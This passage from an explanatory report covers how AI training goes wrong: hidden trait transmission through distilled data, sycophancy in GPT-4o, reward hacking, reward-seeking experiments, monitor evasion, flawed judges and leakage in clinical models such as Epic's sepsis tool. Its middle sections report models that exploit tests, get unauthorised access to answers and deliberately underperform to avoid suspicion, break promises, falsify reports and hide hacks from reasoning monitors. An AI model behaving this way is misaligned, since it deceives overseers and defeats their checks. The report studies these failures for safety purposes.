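In all these cases, a careful reader could see something odd in the bad examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used examples with no such visible signs in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They study distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this, often to make a smaller and cheaper model.

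In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loves owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and punctuation in the right format. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, which never saw the instruction about owls, on 10,000 of these lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases where one model acquires a trait from another model's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait.

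Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. The researchers next used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, a version of GPT-4.1. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. About 10% of the student's answers to the eight open questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that had the right answer and that a language model had judged harmless. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, and some recommended murder.

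Other evidence counts against the possibility that the filters missed a faint reference to owls or violence. When the researchers put the lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change. The trait also passed reliably only between models with the same starting parameters, whereas a hidden reference to owls should have the same meaning whichever model is trained on it. The trait passed in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B.

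Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. For a model with one output and squared-error loss, the argument is short. Teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Write g(x) for the gradient, which describes how the output for input x responds to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the part of that step in the direction of Δ is proportional to

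[g(x₁)·Δ]² + … + [g(xₙ)·Δ]².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so whatever the inputs are about, the student moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, does not move in that direction. A student with different starting parameters has a different g, so the terms are no longer squares and may cancel out. The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it makes the effect plausible but does not show how strong it will be.

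### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

The strength of the effect varies a great deal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A number called the rank determines how many.

Nief and colleagues found that, in open-weight models, a trait passed weakly or not at all when the rank of the low-rank adapter used for training was very low or very high. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in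 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 12.9% when there was none. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way for traits to pass between models.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues agree on several of the facts but give a more general explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's number lists learns a similar vector. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Their explanation also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four animals, adding the vector directly to a model did not change its preferences, and students did not acquire a preference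 for those animals either.

Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in three language models when they trained all the parameters. Students still sometimes learned a steering vector under full training, but more weakly and less consistently, so the two methods may differ only in degree.

Other results suggest that "artefact" is too strong a word. Clarke and colleagues transmitted a trait by fully fine-tuning a small Google model, though in most runs the trait disappeared as training continued. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a simple image classifier. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents investigating the question also found that transmission worked best at intermediate ranks. They restored it at a high rank by adapting only the model's early layers. Transmission is therefore possible at a high rank, and changes to the later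 layers may only interfere with it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the models with the strongest results were fine-tuned with LoRA, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. An effect that occurred only with LoRA would still matter, since LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. There is much less reason to expect the effect when a company trains all of a model's parameters.

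### What single examples cannot show

A trait can be present in a dataset but not visible in any one example. Suppose a model writes 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers, and it has a trait that raises the share of 7s among its digits from 10% to 11%. A single list has 30 digits, so the expected number of 7s rises from 3 to 3.3, while chance typically moves it by about 1.6. Across all the lists, the expected number rises from 30,000 to 33,000, while chance typically moves it by only about 160. A reviewer who reads the lists one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them, but a model that trains on all of them can learn the difference.

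An auditor could detect the extra 7s by comparing the lists with those from an unaltered copy of the same model. The comparison would show that the two models differ, but not whether the difference comes from a preference for owls or a tendency to give dangerous advice.

The effect of an example can also depend on the other examples in the training set. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. An auditor who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them would have judged them harmless, and the 100,000 lists were harmless by themselves.

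In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic stress test, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Screening each example for harmful content is still worthwhile because it removes the obvious cases.

Some remedies concern where data comes from. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking which model produced each dataset and how that model was made. Their results also suggest that distilling from a teacher with a different starting point from the student's can lower the risk, although they warn that traits might still pass if earlier training had made the two models behave alike. Clarke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as a template that only one model uses, before mixing datasets.

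A developer can also examine the trained model. A trial run should use the full mixture of data intended for the final model, and the tests should include prompts that resemble each part of that data, because a backdoor, or misconduct that occurs only under certain conditions, may not appear otherwise. Developers can afford such trials for fine-tuning but not for pretraining, where each one could cost as much as training the final model. Anthropic has trained add-ons that make a model report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and has released 56 models with hidden behaviours so that researchers can practise finding them.

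## Rewards and user ratings as measures of success

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and the reward determines which of them it will give more often. A fault in the reward does the same kind of damage as a fault in the labels. But because the model keeps producing new answers, training can also reinforce answers that score well only because of faults nobody knew the reward had.

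### How developers build a reward

A grader is whatever assigns the reward: a person, a program or another model. People are too slow to rate millions of answers, so a reward model, trained on a smaller number of their comparisons, usually stands in for them. It gives each answer a number r. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

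Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, whatever the reasons for those choices.

When no program can check an answer, developers can give a language model the question, the answer and written criteria, and ask it to grade the answer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as many rounds in which the model being trained writes new answers and a reward model or a model judge scores them.

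Commercial developers combine several such signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The choice of signals and the weight given to each both affect the finished model.

### Why training on a measure differs from measuring with it

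Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is statistical and applies even when nobody is trying to fool the grader.

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The grader's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. This grader measures the model's average quality very well because the errors mostly cancel out. The mean of 10,000 scores will usually be within 0.3 of the true mean.

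It is much worse at identifying an excellent answer, because an answer can get a high score through high quality or a lucky error. When both vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the excess. An answer that scores 80 looks 30 points better than the mean, but its expected quality is only 65. In general,

expected quality = mean + [Q / (Q + E)] × (score − mean),

where Q is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. The table shows what happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

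| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 |

The chosen answer improves as the search widens, but the overestimate grows just as fast. The errors in the table are random, so a model cannot learn to exploit them. Training can be more harmful than this kind of selection when the grader's errors are consistent, as they are for many real graders.

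If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits these choices gives flattery a bonus of 0.41. Such a small preference would hardly matter in a survey of user satisfaction, but in training the model can earn the bonus on every answer. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving far from the original model. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty multiplies the original odds of a flattering answer by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a model that used to flatter in 10% of its answers would do so in more than 85%.

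### The flattery episode of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

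The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.4.

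Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

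The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the reward signal and the trial, even if its answers are not good for users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the figures look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers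 try some updates and comment before release.

OpenAI called its account of the cause an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. The other changes involved memory of past conversations and fresher training data, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed.

### Cheating on automatic tests

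Flattery doesn't affect the results of automatic tests, but a model can pass them without doing the task. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the program is tested on three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one passes every test. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes recent cases of models cheating on tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the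 correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer checking only for implausibly high scores would have missed this.

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more misaligned in situations unlike their training. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, but here the misalignment starts with a faulty reward. A possible explanation is that the model comes to treat passing the grader as a goal separate from doing the task.

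If so, inoculation prompting should help, because it removes the conflict between the instructions and the reward. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy, and Clarke and colleagues found that the added instruction can later trigger misconduct. Correcting the tests addresses the cause more directly, but only for hacks that somebody has noticed.

### Models that side with the grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want will behave the same as one that does what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they gave models false beliefs in which what the grader would reward conflicted with what someone else wanted.

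1. They chose a matter of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned the model under study on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
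4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, whose prompts mentioned neither preference, and compared how often each copy used double quotes.

If the first copy uses double quotes far more often than the second, the model is following the grader. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the model cannot be imitating behavior it read about in them. It also matters that the two parties' preferences conflict, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

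The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

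They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader rose during the run, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets and uncertain in the other two. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

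Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task turns out to require it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

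| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, and the late version's odds rose nearly 70-fold. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so it seems to have assumed this already.

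Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

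The usual way to stop a model from relying on a proxy is to train it on more varied tasks, including some where the proxy gives the wrong answer. This works less well when the proxy is the grader's approval, which by definition earns a high reward in every task. For a fixed amount of training, greater variety could even favour reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one task.

For example, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at one programming task. A trick specific to that task can earn a reward in all of them, and so can the habit of working out what the grader checks. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 different tasks, each specific trick can earn a reward in only 100 attempts, while the general habit can still earn one in all 10,000. Variety favours real programming skill in the same way, so this isn't an argument for narrow training, but variety alone probably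 won't remove reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test arguments like this one.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and plans to cheat often appear in it. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from 2025 on a trick in which a model quits the tests early so that it appears to have passed. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%. Developers may be tempted to make the monitor part of the reward and penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating.

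Google has measured what can happen when training acts directly on the written reasoning. It analysed a small existing run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
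- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence.

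OpenAI's earlier experiment had a slightly different result. When the researchers penalised a model's reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating. Such a penalty can therefore reduce misconduct while removing the developer's best means of finding what remains. This leaves the developer worse off if the remaining cases are the serious ones.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Højmark and colleagues report that monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity revealed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that training on automatically checked tasks doesn't limit how far a model's reasoning can drift from normal language, whereas supervised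 fine-tuning does. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that the original model could not produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, so keeping the reasoning readable may reduce performance somewhat on the hardest tasks.

### Language models as judges

Developers usually check a model judge by comparing its grades with human grades on a sample of answers. High agreement is good evidence that the judge is reliable on that sample, but training changes the answers it will have to grade.

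Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right and 700 are wrong. It wrongly passes seven answers, all containing the phrase "I have checked this result twice", and marks the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 99.3%. An answer with the phrase always passes, while one without it passes only about 30% of the time, so training a model to pass makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the judge passes them all and the reported success rate is 100%. If the model is still right 30% of the time, the judge's accuracy has fallen to 30%.

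In an experiment by Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, graded its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria and was trained with those grades as its reward. Its grading was lenient even before training, when 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number gave the top mark. One trained version began to state in its answers that they deserved full marks. The 60 runs produced very different personalities, from blissful to incoherent, although all of them used the same model and the same questions. Zhong calls it a toy project, and commercial developers use stronger judges with written criteria, but the experiment does show how little a grade without criteria determines what a model learns.

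The kind of mistake a judge makes matters more in training than how often it makes one. The safety judge that Kumar and colleagues used seldom disagreed with human reviewers, but nearly all the disagreements were harms it had missed. It is accurate enough to estimate how many answers in a dataset are unsafe. Using it as a reward would be riskier, because training would encourage the harmful answers it misses.

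Most of the earlier tests for construct validity also work on judges. A developer can submit the same answer twice, or swap the order of two answers, to see whether the verdict changes. They can also pad an answer with repetition, or rewrite a wrong one in a confident tone, to see whether the judge responds to length or style instead of content. For code, they can check whether high grades predict fewer faults in later use. The developer needs to repeat these checks during training, using the answers the model is producing at that point. A high rank on a public test of judges is weaker evidence, because Land and Bikel found a highly ranked reward model that had apparently learned the test's errors.

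### Several graders, held-out measures and corrected tests

Averaging scores from several graders reduces the overestimate in the earlier example, but only to the extent that the graders' errors differ. The table shows what fraction of an answer's apparent lead over the mean is real, assuming each grader's error varies as much as true quality does.

| Number of graders | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared by all graders |
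|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 16 | 94% | 65% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

Sixteen copies of one language model are therefore likely to add less than a few different kinds of grader, such as a set of tests, a specialist and a model from another company. A developer can also use the lowest grade instead of the average. A bad answer then scores well only if every grader overrates it, but one overly strict grader can block good answers.

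A held-out measure plays no part in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the grader, and the developer can stop training. OpenAI had no such measure for flattery in April 2025. The measure has to be of a different kind from the reward, because a second batch of thumbs-up ratings would have had the same fault as the first. It also becomes somewhat less useful each time developers use it to choose between versions. Picking the best of ten versions by a noisy measure produces the same kind of overestimate as picking the best of ten answers, although it puts much less pressure on the measure than training on it for thousands of steps.

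Held-out measures are less reliable for a reward-seeking model, which may try to score well on any test. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised a choice between users and the grader as a test, and one chose the users because it expected that answer to earn the reward. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. However, their method requires a lot of training. The style experiments alone in the o3 study needed 36 separate fine-tuned models for each version examined.

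Correcting the tests is simpler and has direct evidence to support it. In the study of medical calculations by Ye and colleagues, a small model became more accurate when its rewards depended on the corrected answers. For code, a developer can test a submitted program on inputs the model has never seen, where the stored lists in the sorting example would not work. Keeping the grading program where the model cannot access it also helps. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of attempts.

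Such repairs work best before training. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a reward-seeking model for a hack it has already learned may teach it only that this grader now checks for that hack. The model would then pass the corrected test but might still cheat wherever it expects nobody to check.

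## Why test results can overstate safety

A model can get a misleadingly high score without cheating. Often the people who build or test it give it information that it will not have in real use, an error called leakage. In other cases, the test is easier than real use, or the score measures something other than safety.

### Eight kinds of leakage

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) define leakage as a spurious link between inputs and outcome that arises from data collection, sampling or preprocessing, and they distinguish eight kinds. A model that relies on such a link does well in the test but worse on new cases.

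| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Developers score the model on the records it learned from |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps or copy rare cases before dividing the data |
| Joint selection of inputs | They pick the inputs that best predict the outcome in all records, including the test records |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets under two file names |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs |
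| Leakage across time | A model learns from 2021 records and takes a test on forecasting 2020 |
| Related records | Images of one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave borderline cases of autism out of the test |

Filling in missing values before splitting data into training and test sets can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, half of them from patients with a certain disease. A blood test averages 52 in ill patients and 48 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so the best cut-off classifies only 58% of patients correctly. The blood test result is missing for 80% of patients. Before splitting the data, a developer runs software that fills each gap with the average for patients with the same diagnosis. Every filled value is exactly 52 or 48, so a model can infer the diagnosis from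 it. When the model is tested, it classifies all the filled records and 58% of the others correctly, or about 92% overall. In use, the software cannot fill gaps this way because a new patient's diagnosis is unknown. The model then has to guess for 80% of patients, and its accuracy falls to about 52%.

Rescaling the data before dividing it usually does much less harm. If the developer subtracted the average of all 1,000 readings instead of the average of the 800 training readings, the two averages would typically differ by less than 0.2. Copying rare cases to balance a dataset is riskier. If a developer makes ten copies of each rare case and then sets aside a fifth of the data at random for testing, practically every rare case in the test set will have a copy in the training set. Developers can avoid these problems by dividing the data first, calculating any averages from the training set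 alone, and treating the test records as if they belonged to new patients.

Related records split between the training and test sets can inflate test scores, and they are easy to overlook. Suppose researchers have ten tissue images from each of 100 patients and want to predict a gene mutation. If they set aside 200 of the 1,000 images at random, almost every test image will come from a patient whose other images are in the training set. The model can match the test image to that patient's training images and reproduce their label, so it might score 98% in the test but only 70% on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real study of tissue images with this fault.

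The researchers should instead set aside all the images from 20 patients for testing. Their score will be lower and less certain. If the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all wrong, 200 images from 20 patients provide little more information than 20 images from different patients, and the margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to about 20. Dividing the data by image would be correct only for a product used to follow patients whose earlier images were in its training data.

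Kapoor and Narayanan's Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists surveys that found such errors. At its last update, in May 2024, the list covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields, up from 329 papers in 17 fields in 2022. One survey of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total is probably an undercount, because most of the surveys in the 2022 list did not check the papers' code. It also does not reliably show how common leakage is in research as a whole, because the list includes only fields where someone looked for errors and found them.

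Leakage can account for the most impressive results in a field. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had published their data and code. Four of them claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and only those four contained errors. Three of the four had filled in missing values incorrectly or reused data with that problem. None of the errors could have been found just by reading the papers. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three papers, and in the fourth their advantage in area under the curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

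### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly but often struggle to recognise. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that updates its estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the outcome as cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The recorded outcome was therefore a closer measure of whether and when staff noticed sepsis than of the disease itself.

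Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

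Jercich quotes Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that checks many patients. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the one about the threshold is a weak defense of Epic's model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and the area under the curve does not depend on any one threshold. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's figure may well describe how accurately the model predicted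 its own recorded outcome, which is not what a hospital needs to know.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results, based on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model's sensitivity (recall) was 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 41.5% over the whole hospital stay. The first figure excludes 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came outside the six-hour window, and counting them as missed would lower it to 10%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

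An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the model at different points in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
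| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last result is slightly worse than chance. The likely reason is leakage through illegitimate inputs. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures or antibiotics, those orders enter the patient's record and the model's score rises. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so even a test that uses only predictions made before that point credits the model with what doctors already suspected. Early predictions are also based on less data, which could explain part of the drop.

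Epic responded to this study, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, by saying that other organisations had reported better patient outcomes after adopting the model. Better outcomes would not show that the model predicts anything new, because an alert could speed up treatment by reminding staff of something they already half suspect.

### The newer sepsis model

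In 2022 Epic released a second version, which learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also train it further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the study supported the company's figures. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff ordered cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

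False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

The test result also depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 visits and stays in Massachusetts. The area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions they used. Two thirds of these people went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75 with the definition that had given 0.89 for the whole group.

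*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two results, 0.86 and 0.62, for the same model on the same 31,951 patient stays. The higher result comes from the usual method, which takes one score per stay. For a patient with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. The method leaves out false alarms that a sepsis patient sets off before those eight hours. It also favours the model because most patients without sepsis leave within hours, which gives them little time to set off a false alarm.

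The lower figure comes from checking scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse sees. The hourly method gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 by the usual method. When the researchers muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later, correct one. Tufts Medicine, where the data came from, used a version without local training. Wong and colleagues used a similar method to test locally trained versions and got 0.75 to 0.85, so the hourly method is probably not the only reason for the low figure.

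Even the clinical definition of sepsis may place its onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time defined by Sepsis-3. A model that predicts this onset four hours ahead could therefore appear early in a test but still raise the alarm after the clinicians would have started antibiotics.

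### Test questions in training data

For a generative model, leakage usually means that its training data contained test questions. Researchers publish most benchmarks, or standard tests, online, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how the questions reach training data. Web crawlers collect the original files, and blog posts and teaching materials repeat questions with their solutions. Fine-tuning datasets may contain close imitations of the questions, and some developers deliberately add test questions to improve their models' rankings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text generated by other models can remain after exact copies are deleted.

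If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share a of new questions right, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) × a.

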